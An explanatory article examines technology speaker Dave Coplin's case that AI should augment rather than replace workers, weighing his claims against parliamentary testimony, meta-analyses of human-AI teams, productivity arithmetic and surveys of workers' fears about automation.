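# Dave Coplin's case that AI should augment workers, not replace them

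## Who Dave Coplin is and what he claims about AI and work

Dave Coplin is a British technology speaker, author and consultant who has argued since the mid-2010s that artificial intelligence (AI) should extend what people can do at work instead of taking the work away from them. He became known as Chief Envisioning Officer at Microsoft UK and now runs his own consultancy, The Envisioners. His background is in corporate technology, not economics or AI research, and he has made his case mainly in two business books, conference talks, press interviews and one appearance before a parliamentary committee. His argument is part of a wider dispute over whether new machines mostly help workers or mostly replace them.

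### Career and books

Coplin earned a degree in information technology in business at Manchester Metropolitan University and later became a director of technology architecture and research at the accounting firm KPMG. He joined Microsoft in 2005 as a strategy consultant, became its national technology officer in 2009 and took the envisioning title in 2010, according to *Dave Coplin*, a profile by the speaker agency Champions Speakers. In September 2017, Daily Research News reported in *Microsoft Veteran Launches 'Envisioning' Consultancy* that he had left Microsoft after twelve years to start The Envisioners.

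Dave Coplin invented his own job title, chief envisioning officer. When a member of Parliament asked him what it meant, he answered that he had been "fed up with my industry talking about the technology" while ignoring the people who use it. The exchange is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the transcript of a hearing on 28 June that year. Coplin wanted to decide first what people should be able to do in the future, and then what technology and policy they would need. He added that a job about the future of humanity deserved a certain pomposity. Most of what he says about AI also starts with what people want and works back to the technology.

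Coplin worked for a company that sells AI, and he now advises organisations on adopting technology. London Speaker Bureau's *Dave Coplin* lists Microsoft, Google and Facebook among his clients. These ties are a reason to want independent evidence for his more optimistic predictions, but they don't show that the predictions are false.

His first book, *Business Reimagined* (2013), was about collaborative and flexible working. He raised the same concerns in a talk at the RSA, a London society that hosts public lectures. According to the summary in Cognitive Media's *Re-imagining Work*, he asked why 71% of the American workforce felt disengaged from their jobs and why employers distrusted flexible working. AI became prominent in his second book.

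### From information overload to AI

Coplin's *The Rise of the Humans: How to outsmart the digital deluge* appeared in May 2014. The deluge is the daily flood of email, alerts, news feeds and data. Coplin argued that computers risked becoming "information firehoses" that keep people from meaningful work. He drew on research finding that office workers need 15 to 23 minutes to return to a task after an interruption and manage only about 11 minutes of real work at a stretch, according to *Don’t sleepwalk into the future*, a ZDNet review that his publisher, Harriman House, reprinted. He compared the way people take in information to bad eating, with too much snacking and bingeing and too little digestion.

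Coplin put much of the blame on habit. *The Rise of the Humans*, a Microsoft blog post about the book, describes his view that people use technology to speed up old ways of working when they could be rethinking the work. For example, someone might clear their inbox faster but still spend the day on email.

Coplin argued against switching everything off, because the flood of information includes some that is valuable. A hospital that compares readmissions by ward and room, for example, might find the room that is reinfecting patients. Nobody can read it all, so software has to sort it. He looked to machine learning for this, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and he expected it to replace much of the "handmade" software of the time. Under his division of labour, machines would carry out tasks that follow rules, deal with the normal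 cases and flag the exceptions, while people would frame the questions, interrogate the data and handle whatever had been flagged.

Coplin first saw AI as a remedy for overload, and this shapes what he says later about jobs. A manager with too much email loses nothing when a machine takes it over, but a clerk who is paid to process that email may lose a good deal.

Coplin's division of labour between people and machines also relied on what machines could not do in 2014. According to the blog post, he reassured readers that machines can only answer questions that people have given them. The ZDNet review similarly observed that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not attempt a crossword. That was true of Deep Blue, but today's language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, can solve crosswords and propose questions worth asking. The case for leaving the questions to people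 can therefore no longer rest on machines being unable to ask them.

### Tasks, jobs and two ways to use a machine

A task is one piece of work, such as typing a letter. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Augmentation means using a machine to help a person do more or better work, while replacement means using a machine to do the work instead of the person.

The same software can augment some workers and replace others, as happened with the typing pool of the 1950s. Michael Osborne, an Oxford specialist in machine learning who testified at the same 2016 hearing, pointed out that word-processing software never made coffee or small talk, as typists did. It still did enough of their tasks to end the job. Managers who used to dictate letters to the pool, however, could now write and correct them at their desks. Whether "word processors augment people" is true therefore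 depends on which people the speaker has in mind, and this applies to AI too.

Whether AI replaces or augments workers also depends on the task. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of a car, whose automatic transmission takes over gear changes from the driver, while its safety systems help the driver watch blind spots and prevent skids. According to the essay, AI automates expertise in some tasks and collaborates with experts in others, but it cannot do both at once in the same task. Which it does depends on the system's design and on how someone chooses to use it.

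### His position in his own words

Coplin put his view most plainly in an undated interview with the technology site EM360, given while he was still at Microsoft. He said the company wanted technology to anticipate what people are doing, "not to replace them, but to help them go further", and that this aim drives Microsoft. He saw human behaviour as the biggest obstacle, because people tend to use new technology the way they used the old.

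He has made the same point to other audiences. At an advertising conference in London, apparently in 2016, he said that AI's power and accuracy complement human creativity and emotion, and claimed that the two together are "more powerful than either is alone", according to *Fears that robots will take over are holding back technology* by Trotman, a Microsoft writer. He also complained to business leaders of "pointless rhetoric about humans vs machines", according to Business Insider's *Microsoft exec*.

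"Humans plus machines" is the short name for the alternative. An agency's page, *Dave Coplin Keynote Speaker, Virtual Event Speaker*, lists it as one of his speaking topics. In the interviews and talks, he attacks the opposite phrase, "humans versus machines", more often than he uses this one.

### A forecast, a design goal and a piece of advice

"Technology is here to augment what we do," Coplin told the business leaders. This could be a prediction about what AI will do to work or a claim about what AI should be for. It also contains implicit advice, because someone who believes it will stop trying to outperform the machine. Coplin tends to slip between these meanings, but they need to be separated because evidence against one may not count against the others.

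Coplin forecasts that AI will mostly extend what people can do. In his evidence to Parliament, he spoke of new markets and opportunities in place of "massive disruption in the workforce". His forecast gains support if employment and wages hold up in the occupations where AI can do a large share of the tasks, or if people who leave those occupations find comparable work elsewhere. It loses support if employers in those occupations cut staff or stop hiring while output stays the same and no comparable work appears. Accounts from employees who are happy with their AI tools are weak evidence either way, because they leave out the people who lost their jobs or were never hired.

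Coplin's record as a forecaster is more mixed than the slogan suggests. In *Bankers beware*, a Telegraph interview, Burn-Callander (2014) reported that he expected robots to be running the City of London within ten years, making investment bankers and analysts redundant. The date and the redundancies are her paraphrase. His quoted words, "the City could be run by algorithms", are milder. If the paraphrase is accurate, the forecast was wrong, because plenty of bankers and analysts were still at work when the ten years ended in August 2024.

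Still, in the interview Coplin expected AI to hollow out whole professions, while people who work with their hands would have "jobs for life", which is hard to square with reading him as denying that AI replaces people. The newspaper City A.M. replied with an optimistic case for augmentation in *Robots won’t take all City jobs*. It drew on the economist David Autor's argument that automation can raise the value of the human work it cannot do. Building sites need fewer workers because of machinery, for example, but the guidance and judgement of those who remain are worth more.

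Some years later, in Champions Speakers' *Interview with Dave Coplin*, he took a middle position. He said that AI works on patterns, so it can replicate an element of any profession that does too, including accountancy. In exchange, it offers people "free time", and success will depend on what they choose to do with it. That is an attractive prospect for someone self-employed, but an employee's saved hours usually belong to the employer, who can use them to provide more interesting work, shorten the week or reduce the payroll. The forecast depends on which of these employers choose, which the interview doesn't cover.

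Coplin's design goal is that developers should build AI to extend people. Even if AI put millions out of work, that would not refute the goal, because Coplin could reply that companies had built or used it badly. The goal should be judged on whether it is achievable and worth the cost. It looks sound where designers have a real choice and where a person with a machine does better work than the machine alone. Where the machine alone does as well or better, keeping a person involved costs money and may lower quality, and competition will push buyers towards using the machine alone.

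"The humans choose," Coplin told the advertising conference, referring to people deciding when to let a digital assistant act for them. At work, however, the employer often makes that choice about someone else's tasks. Employers can use a product designed to assist workers as a reason to employ fewer people.

Coplin came closer to this difficulty in *My Digital Hero*, an article he wrote for New Digital Age after leaving Microsoft. He urged organisations to escape the "tyranny of 'efficiency'" and aim for effectiveness, and asked what good an efficient product is if nobody loves it. This gives employers a commercial motive for augmentation. It also makes a testable prediction that companies that use AI to improve what they offer will, over time, beat those that use it only to cut costs. If the cost-cutters win, appeals to good design won't stop many employers from copying them.

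Coplin advises people not to compete with machines at what machines do well. He told the Telegraph that technology is an opportunity to "play to our strengths as humans". He based this on Moravec's paradox, an observation by robotics researchers in the 1980s that machines can easily do things people find hard, such as complex calculation, but have great difficulty with things people find easy, such as picking things up. He therefore thought nurses and chefs were safer than traders, and he has since put more emphasis on creativity and empathy.

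A test of the advice would compare workers who moved towards tasks that machines do badly with similar workers who stayed put, to see who kept their jobs and earned more. It would also need to measure how long machines stay bad at those tasks, because training for a human strength is worth little if machines acquire it before the training ends. But the advice doesn't depend on the forecast that AI will help most workers. It could be excellent even if AI replaces a great many people, and it could fail a worker who is too old or too poor to retrain even if the forecast is right.

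### Since ChatGPT

Coplin's documented argument predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The Champions Speakers interview is his latest statement on AI and work, in his own words, that can be even roughly dated. The agency dates it to 2022, but early 2021 is more likely because one question asks which industries will dominate 2021 and Coplin refers to ten months of digital change in the pandemic.

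Coplin continued to speak publicly. Bdaily's *The North East is open for business* (2023) names him in the line-up of TechNExt, a technology festival in north-east England, but does not record what he said about AI. He also has a YouTube channel about the future of work, according to ICT Spring's *Dave Coplin*, a conference biography, so he may well have made later remarks on the subject.

Speaker agencies instead describe a talk called "Learning to thrive in a generative AI world", about AI that produces text, images or computer code. According to London Speaker Bureau's undated abstract, this technology will automate many current tasks, affect every role over the next decade and create "winners and losers". Speakers Associates' *Dave Coplin* presents the same talk as a choice between automating existing work and reinventing it. Both are sales texts, not quotations. If they reflect Coplin's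 thinking, he now expects more upheaval than he described to Parliament in 2016, but his recommendation has barely changed since the *New Digital Age* article. The losers in the abstract are those who seek only efficiency, which in a talk for business audiences mostly means organisations. The abstract doesn't address employees of winning organisations whose tasks the software has taken over.

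## Why he expects AI to extend workers, and the objections

Coplin gave some of his reasons to Parliament in 2016 and others in later interviews. Together they make an argument with four premises: personal computers extended what people could do, and AI does the same; AI only processes patterns, so work will still need human judgement; a person with a machine achieves more than the same person alone; and the gain goes into new markets and free time, not redundancy. The argument depends most on the last premise, because the other three could all be true of a firm that dismisses half its staff.

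His forecast for the labour market changed over these years. In June 2016 he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the way forward was "not about massive disruption in the workforce". Later in the same session, while explaining what Microsoft had learned from Tay, a chatbot that users had tricked into abusive remarks, he named call centres as "one of the great areas of disruption that is about to come". He said artificial agents would transform the industry and asked whether customers should know that they are not talking to a human being, but he didn't mention the staff.

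By 2019 he was talking about the whole economy. "I think we're heading into big disruption in the labour market," he said after a talk at an education conference, according to FE News' *Big Disruption In The Labour Market*. His forecast had become more pessimistic, but he still wanted "humans plus machines" and expected today's pupils to work with algorithms, "hopefully hand in hand". The change may have been smaller than the two headline phrases imply, since his call-centre remark shows that he already expected upheaval in at least one large industry when he played it down for the workforce in general.

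### The lesson of the personal computer

Coplin told the committee that the story of the personal computer was about "how we augment humanity". He offered no figures, but Angus Knowles-Cutler, vice chairman of the consulting firm Deloitte, had given some on the previous panel that supported Coplin's case. Knowles-Cutler reported that technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs in 15 years and had directly or indirectly created 3.5 million. The new jobs paid on average £10,000 more than the old ones, and every nation and region of the UK had benefited overall.

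These totals don't show whether the people who lost jobs moved into the new ones. Knowles-Cutler said that half the secretarial, travel agent, counter clerk and librarian jobs had gone, while the new jobs were in technology, creative work, business services and care. Lost secretarial jobs are also easy to count, but crediting a new job in business services indirectly to technology takes a good deal of interpretation, and Knowles-Cutler didn't explain to the committee how Deloitte had done it.

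He was more guarded about the future. Deloitte, working with Michael Osborne and Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, estimated that about 35% of British jobs could be automated in the next 10 to 20 years, "purely from a technology ...". The estimate did not predict how many people would be out of work, because it left out political resistance, the difficulty of installing the technology and the low cost of the workers it would replace, all of which slow adoption. Still, he thought the country might be entering "new territory".

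Osborne told the committee that earlier machines mostly replaced manual work, but algorithms were starting to replace cognitive work as well, which made it much less clear what people alone would still do. He also expected what happened to the typing pool to happen again with driverless vehicles, which might not chat to passengers or load their bags but could still be cheap enough to replace many drivers. Coplin therefore has to show that the tasks machines do badly are worth paying people to do.

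One of Coplin's own examples is awkward for his case. To show what artificial agents would do for people, he said that travellers now have to search for flights, hotels and things to do, but in future they would name a destination and software would negotiate the rest. That would extend what the traveller can do, but it would not help the travel agent, whose occupation Knowles-Cutler had listed among those already cut in half.

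The car industry shows how hard it is to settle the matter from history. Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB, who testified beside Coplin, said that automation had made British car plants more productive and led them to hire thousands of people. Knowles-Cutler had just described the same industry as a success with "many fewer people" than in the 1970s. Both may be right, if the plants would otherwise have lost their business to better-equipped rivals abroad. Job counts alone can't establish whether machines helped car workers, because that depends on how many jobs there would have been without the machines.

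### Pattern processing and human judgement

Jim Dowd, a member of the committee, suggested that a chatbot was "all processing, not understanding". Coplin agreed, and said even the term artificial intelligence was "bogus at this point" because the software was only processing against an established pattern. About five years later, in the Champions Speakers interview, he used the same observation to warn accountants and others whose work follows patterns, though it sounds reassuring for anyone whose work takes judgement.

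The observation supports the warning better than it supports the reassurance. The reassurance holds only if a machine can't reproduce judgement from patterns, and Osborne had given the committee a reason to doubt that. He said people had long thought translation too complex for an algorithm, until researchers made progress by collecting enormous quantities of translated text. A company that wants a French contract in English cares more about whether the translation is right than whether the software understands the contract.

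As of late 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, do much of the work in at least one highly skilled occupation. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's production code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial brief from 金融界, reported that the company's amended filing with American securities regulators put the share of code contributions in September at over 90%. A Fortune (2026) headline in January put the share at 100% for both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. The head of Anthropic's coding tool had said "pretty much 100%", but the company's own count of production code four months later was lower.

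The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of an engineer's job, because engineers also decide what to build, check the code and answer for it. The amount of code doesn't measure its value either. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each shipped about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and The Decoder noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear. In the third quarter, according to the filing, they shipped more than 45 times as much, but few people would conclude that each engineer had become 45 times as useful. Still, writing code used to take up a large part of an engineer's day, and at Anthropic it now takes up very little.

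AI agents have also done almost all the work of a systematic review, in which scholars gather and combine every relevant experiment on a question. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had agents screen 15,495 records, assess the full text of the 2,403 that looked promising, select 420 papers and extract the numbers. The three researchers wrote the rules in advance and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They warn that the agents may have missed or misread some studies, and that the human checks were small. Still, the agents did work that would once have taken research assistants months, and much of it involved judging whether a study met the criteria.

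Some evidence also supports Coplin. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about planning, and Claude made most of those about execution. This is close to the arrangement Coplin described in 2014, with people framing the questions and machines carrying out the work. Users with more expertise got more work done per instruction, which suggests that knowing a field still helps.

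How long human planning will remain valuable is less certain. When Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with the choices of human researchers, Claude's success rate rose from 51% to 64%, according to The Next Web. The length of the tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. People still do most of the planning in the coding sessions, but it would be rash to base a career, or a theory of work, on the assumption that machines can't do it.

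Coplin's better argument for human judgement doesn't depend on what machines lack. In 2019 he listed accountability among the skills of the future. He told FE News that an answer isn't right just because an algorithm produced it, and that "we still push the buttons". A patient or client may want a person to answer for a decision however good the software becomes, and the law may require it. The need for accountability gives employers a reason to keep some workers, but much less reason to keep all of them, because one accountable engineer can direct many agents and one accountant can sign off work that used to need a team.

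### What people and machines achieve together

Coplin usually claims that people with machines can achieve more than they could on their own. Trotman reported that Coplin went further at the advertising conference, saying that the two together are more powerful than either alone. The difference matters for jobs. If a person with a machine outperforms the person alone, an employer has a reason to buy the machine. But the employer has a reason to keep the person only if the pair also outperforms the machine alone, or if something other than performance requires a human.

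The modest version of Coplin's case has good support, some of it from the industry he expected artificial agents to transform. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and his colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who had access to an AI assistant. The assistant, trained on millions of service transcripts, recommended replies while workers chatted with customers. With it, workers resolved 14% more issues per hour, and novice and low-skilled workers 34% more, as Legge (2025) reported for Stanford's business school. Workers who used it were also less likely to quit.

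This is about as clear a case of augmentation as anyone has measured, and the workers who needed the most help gained the most. But the comparison is between people with the assistant and people without it, so it doesn't show how many conversations the software could have handled alone. Augmentation also doesn't guarantee that the number of jobs will hold. If customers raise no more issues than before, a team that resolves 14% more per hour needs about 12% fewer hours, and a team of novices needs about 25% fewer.

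In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They distinguished augmentation, in which the pair does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which it does better than either the person or the AI alone. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual results. On average, the pair beat the person alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.23. These averages support Coplin's usual claim that people do better with AI than without it, but not the stronger claim that the pair also does better than AI alone.

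The effect depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, adding the AI produced synergy, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single set of experiments. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

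In more than 95% of the systems in that analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Coplin recommends this arrangement when he says that humans still push the buttons. It works well in the bird task. In the hotel-review task, keeping a person in charge reduces accuracy, so an employer who cares only about accuracy would remove the person.

Trained professionals have this problem too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research which found that radiologists who received an AI's predictions did no better on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the image.

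The experiments of 2020 to 2023 mostly predate generative AI, but so far people don't seem to work better with the newer systems. In the 2026 analysis, which covers only generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average predicts much about a particular workplace. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems in it are weaker than those now on sale.

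One of their findings is a particular problem for Coplin's case. AI improved human performance most in the experiments where the AI alone outperformed the human alone. The largest gains from augmentation therefore tend to come from tasks where the person is least necessary. A company that reports huge gains from giving its staff an AI assistant may soon try using the AI to replace them.

But the same analysis supports Coplin on how to design the work. Human-AI pairs did better, relative to both the person alone and the better of the two, when each handled a different part of the task than when both attempted the whole. This is a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test it. If it holds, employers should give people the parts they do better and stop asking them to second-guess a stronger machine. That is a sensible version of "humans plus machines", but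 it also means the human share of the work shrinks whenever the machine becomes better than people at another part.

These experiments can't show how many people an employer needs. They measure speed, accuracy or quality on a set task, and leave out trust, legal responsibility and what a worker learns. The 2024 analysis also excluded tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where cooperation would look best. A hospital may have good reasons to keep a doctor who doesn't make scan readings more accurate, but they differ from the reason Coplin gave the advertisers.

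### Where the gain goes

Knowles-Cutler gave the best illustration of the new markets that Coplin expected. As a graduate analyst in 1985, he had spent 12 hours in a library with microfiches, a hand calculator and the help of six librarians. A colleague later did the same work in 40 minutes. He said this hadn't destroyed his industry, which had grown much larger since 1985.

Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so the analyst had become 18 times as productive at that work. The hours needed equal the amount of research clients want divided by the amount one analyst produces per hour. If productivity rises 18-fold, total hours hold steady only if demand also rises 18-fold. If demand rises sixfold, which would be a very large increase in most industries, the hours of paid work still fall by two thirds.

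Lower prices could produce some of that demand. Suppose analysts' time is the only cost and the firm passes on the whole saving, so the price of a piece of research falls to an eighteenth of what it was. Analysts' total hours then stay the same if each 1% cut in price raises demand by about 1%, which economists call a price elasticity of one. A sixfold rise in demand corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. Coplin's optimism therefore fits goods that people buy much more of when they get cheaper, but it fits badly where demand is nearly fixed, as it is for company audits.

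The size of the gain matters as much as the kind of product. The customer-support agents needed only 14% more enquiries to stay fully occupied, and a growing business might find those in a year or two. After an 18-fold gain, the work would have to grow 18-fold to keep the same number of people fully occupied. AI that helps a little is therefore fairly safe for employment, but AI that does nearly the whole task can threaten jobs even though it also extends the person who uses it.

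The sum applies to hours spent on one task, and an analyst whose research takes 40 minutes can spend the rest of the day on something else. Knowles-Cutler said that analysts did this, and it is the strongest reply available to Coplin. They could do so because their employer had other tasks that they were able to do and that clients would pay for. Knowles-Cutler's account doesn't say what happened to the six librarians who had helped when the research took a 12-hour day. They were not needed for the 40-minute version, and librarians were on his own list of jobs that had halved in number.

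Coplin describes the time AI saves as "free time", while Shamus Rae, chief executive of Engine B, which makes AI for professional services firms, describes it as a cut in labour hours. "We're aiming to get rid of 20% of labour hours in three years," he said in *Copilots* (2024), an article by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, that presents AI as a partner. If Rae's customers reached that target, their accountants would have a fifth of their time free, or the firms would need a fifth fewer accountants. To keep all their accountants fully occupied, the firms would have to find 25% more work.

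New markets may not make up for the loss even if they appear. When the committee asked Osborne whether Knowles-Cutler was too optimistic, he said no. He expected many new occupations but worried about their pay. Deloitte's figures for the previous 15 years showed new jobs paying better than old ones. But in Osborne's example, a lorry driver who loses his job to an autonomous vehicle might find a service job that pays much less, because the social skills that are hardest to automate are also common, and employers don't pay much for them.

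## Fear of automation and the skills people will need

A lorry driver who expects automation to push him into worse-paid work has good reason to fear it. Coplin worries that when such fear dominates how society talks about AI, it puts children off technology and could lead people to reject something they need. He would rather start with what AI makes possible and teach people skills that will still be useful when machines do the calculating.

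### Optimism first

At the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's 2016 hearing, the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by asking whether AI would eliminate jobs. Coplin objected to the question, saying that talk of humans versus machines "sets us off on the wrong foot". He wanted a conversation about creativity, not about automation and saving labour.

Coplin was particularly concerned about children. He said the usual images of robots and computers were dystopian, and that schools should show pupils how creative they can be rather than frighten them off "with a bunch of science". He wanted role models who combined empathy and creativity with technical skill, and thought they would also help reduce the gender imbalance in science and technology.

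Mike Wilson, the robotics manager who testified beside him, described a different problem. He said a Lego competition for schools was already getting young children very excited about robots, but their interest dropped off because the education system had no next stage to offer them. If he was right, better courses would help these children more than better publicity. Neither man gave the committee any data on this.

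Coplin said that, as a general rule, discussion of AI has to start from "a naively optimistic view", which he described as "unicorns and rainbows". Once people understand what AI offers, they can work backwards to how someone might misuse it. He feared that if they start with the dangers, they will decide they can't trust the technology, stop using it and finally turn it off, which he said would be "game over" for him as a technologist.

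Coplin had a point about knowing the benefits. Nobody can sensibly weigh the risks of AI in medicine without some idea of what it might do for people with cancer, one of his examples. But his own account of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted 16 hours, is a good argument against starting out naive. He admitted that Microsoft should have foreseen the abuse and that "we were a bit too naive about it", and said he would build in filters next time. A team that began by asking how people would misuse Tay might have built those filters before the launch, which could have kept it running.

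### The risks he accepts

Coplin acknowledged that AI has risks. He told the committee that algorithms take on the biases of the people who write them, using tea as an example. A British programmer's algorithm would warm the pot and scald the tea bags with boiling water, while a North American's would serve a cup of lukewarm water with the bag and milk already in it, so it matters to the drinker who wrote the algorithm. Coplin also wanted people to be able to inspect the rules or patterns behind a result, and the makers of an algorithm to be held accountable for what it does. He asked the government for a "safety net" covering accountability, privacy and bias.

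The tea example suits software whose rules a programmer has written down. A language model picks up much of its bias from the text it learns from, so a user learns fairly little from knowing who its engineers are, and the model has no written rules for anyone to read. Coplin knew that AI learns from data, because he had just explained Tay's behaviour that way. His demand for transparency was reasonable, but it is much harder to meet than the example implies.

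Blackwood asked how much progress the industry had made in checking systems that keep learning after their release. Coplin said he wasn't that familiar with the specifics. This is a sizeable gap in his case for optimism, because people need a way to check whether they can trust a machine.

In an October 2016 report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for work on bias, transparency and verification, and for a standing commission on AI. Its members had heard a great deal about what could go wrong, but they still wanted a national strategy to help robotics and AI grow. This one example doesn't disprove Coplin's spiral, but it shows that a frank discussion of risk doesn't have to start one.

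### Whether worry stops people using AI

In the largest recent survey, a growing minority of workers fear for their jobs. The polling company Gallup questioned 23,717 employed Americans in February 2026, and 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), who reported the results for the Associated Press in *‘I don’t need help’*, also gave workers' reasons for not using the AI tools available to them. The most common reason, at 46%, was that they preferred to keep working as they do now. About four in ten had ethical objections, worried about data privacy or didn't believe AI could help with their work. Fear of losing their job was a less common reason.

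Distrust, the start of Coplin's spiral, seems to matter more than fear of replacement. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a survey of American workers, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared replacement, or about 13% and 6% of everyone surveyed. Optimism does little to address this kind of distrust. Elizabeth Bloch, a Louisiana employment lawyer whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, has looked at what AI offers, as Coplin recommends. She uses ChatGPT to make her letters more diplomatic, but has found that AI invents information when she tries it for legal research.

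*Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examines whether worry about AI was linked to its use among 2,257 employees of a single organisation. Employees who thought AI threatened their skills were about as likely to use it as those who didn't. Those who thought it threatened their status were slightly less likely to use it, but the difference could be due to chance. The people most likely to use AI had jobs that called for varied skills and gave them freedom over how to work. The survey covered one organisation at one time, and several of the researchers work for technology companies, so it can't establish that worry has no effect. It does suggest that an employer who wants staff to use AI should look at their jobs before trying to ease their worries.

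Fear of AI does not seem to keep people from using it. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports that in Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs as those who used it a few times a month or year. He suggests that people who watch a tool speed up their work start to wonder whether they are still needed.

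Worry may still slow adoption in some places. In Britain, the GMB union found that 48% of workers worry that AI will take their job, and TechRadar's *Half of workers worry AI will still take their job* suggests that this could be reducing uptake. But the same article reports that the use of AI agents rose 90% in a year, so people are not abandoning the technology.

Coplin's case is stronger if he is claiming only that fear does harm. Gallup surveyed the same workers repeatedly, so Makridis could compare each worker's answers over time. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they had no such concern, and their burnout was 0.18 standard deviations higher. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. The harm falls largely on people who already use AI, and telling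 them about its potential may not help, because they see that potential every day.

Makridis found that good management did help ease the fear of automation. Employees who felt respected, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven percentage points less likely to report it. This is encouraging if considerate employers are also less likely to cut jobs, but otherwise their staff are just less worried about the same risk.

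### When fear is an accurate reading

Makridis also matched Gallup's respondents to estimates of the share of their occupation's tasks that generative AI can do. The larger the share, the more likely respondents were to fear for their jobs, and he concludes that they are "responding to a real concern". Consistent with this, 40% of white-collar workers in *What is Work For?* (2026) were concerned about AI replacing their job, compared with 29% of manual and service workers, as one would expect of a technology that mostly works with text, images and code.

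People who use AI also report that it has already changed their work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) analyses answers from 26,104 European workers who use a computer in their jobs. Those who used generative AI were 12.9 percentage points more likely than similar workers to say that technology had taken over some of their tasks, and 10.1 points more likely to say it had created new ones. Both figures are based on self-reports, and neither shows how many jobs will be lost. But if workers who have seen tasks disappear fear automation, their fear comes from experience rather than from films about robots.

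Some workers may worry too little about automation. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in 2022. On average, respondents underestimated how automatable their own occupation was, and those in the most automatable occupations made the least accurate estimates. Coplin's optimistic starting point would be risky for them, because they may need to prepare without knowing it.

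The three economists then tested whether a warning would make people prepare. They told a randomly chosen group what share of their occupation's core tasks a computer or machine could do, and told the rest nothing. The warning made people more concerned about their working future. In highly automatable occupations, it also raised the stated likelihood of taking further training by 4.6 percentage points, from 37.6%, and of retraining for another career by 5.2 points. Yet those warned were no more likely than the others to ask for information about courses. Respondents said the main obstacles to training, which a warning does not remove, were money, lack of support from their employer and lack of time.

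PrometAI's *The Economics of Transparency in Talent Markets*, an interview with the economist Christopher Rauh, describes a survey of nearly 4,300 American workers that he conducted with the economist Marta Golin. Workers who feared automation were unlikely to retrain or change occupation, but they were more likely to support unions, redistribution and higher taxes. This differs from the response Coplin feared. These workers seem to want protection from the technology's consequences, which is compatible with keeping the technology.

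Good news may do more than warnings to get people into training. For *Unwilling to Reskill?*, Delfino, Garnero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on moving into new occupations and gave some participants data on what those occupations pay. The data raised their interest and led more of them to take up real training. The most important personal factor was whether people felt they would fit the new occupation. Both results support Coplin, who wanted to show people what they stood to gain and give them role models they could identify with. But the participants received pay figures, which are much more useful than vague optimism.

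Warnings may also work better on employers, who control much of the time and money that workers lack. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with German tax advisers, information about automation raised the share of firms planning further staff training from 76% to about 81%. Whether training can make up for lost jobs depends on there being other jobs to train for.

### Creativity and the arts

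Coplin spoke to FE News in March 2019 at Digifest, a conference run by Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities. He said education still prepared children for a "Victorian production line", though they would be working with algorithms. He said people "shouldn't be trying to out calculate computers" and should instead develop creativity, empathy and accountability.

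Coplin used "creativity" to mean not only artistic talent but also the ability to solve problems nobody anticipated, think differently and quickly, and explain what you want. This built on his 2016 argument to Parliament that schools should stop separating science from the arts because "without art and creativity, innovation is dead". He was proud that Britain had put computer science on the curriculum, but wanted every pupil to be able to use technology well, including those who didn't want to become computer scientists.

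Others at the hearing supported Coplin's general idea. Wilson said that engineers need creativity to find new uses for automation. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte said that employers were looking for "purple people", who combine a knowledge of technology (blue) with a knowledge of business and people (red). Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, said that people at the cutting edge often do not have both kinds of skill, so his agency brings companies and universities together on joint projects. His remark suggests an easier way to get the mixture Coplin wanted, because a team can be creative and technical without every member being both.

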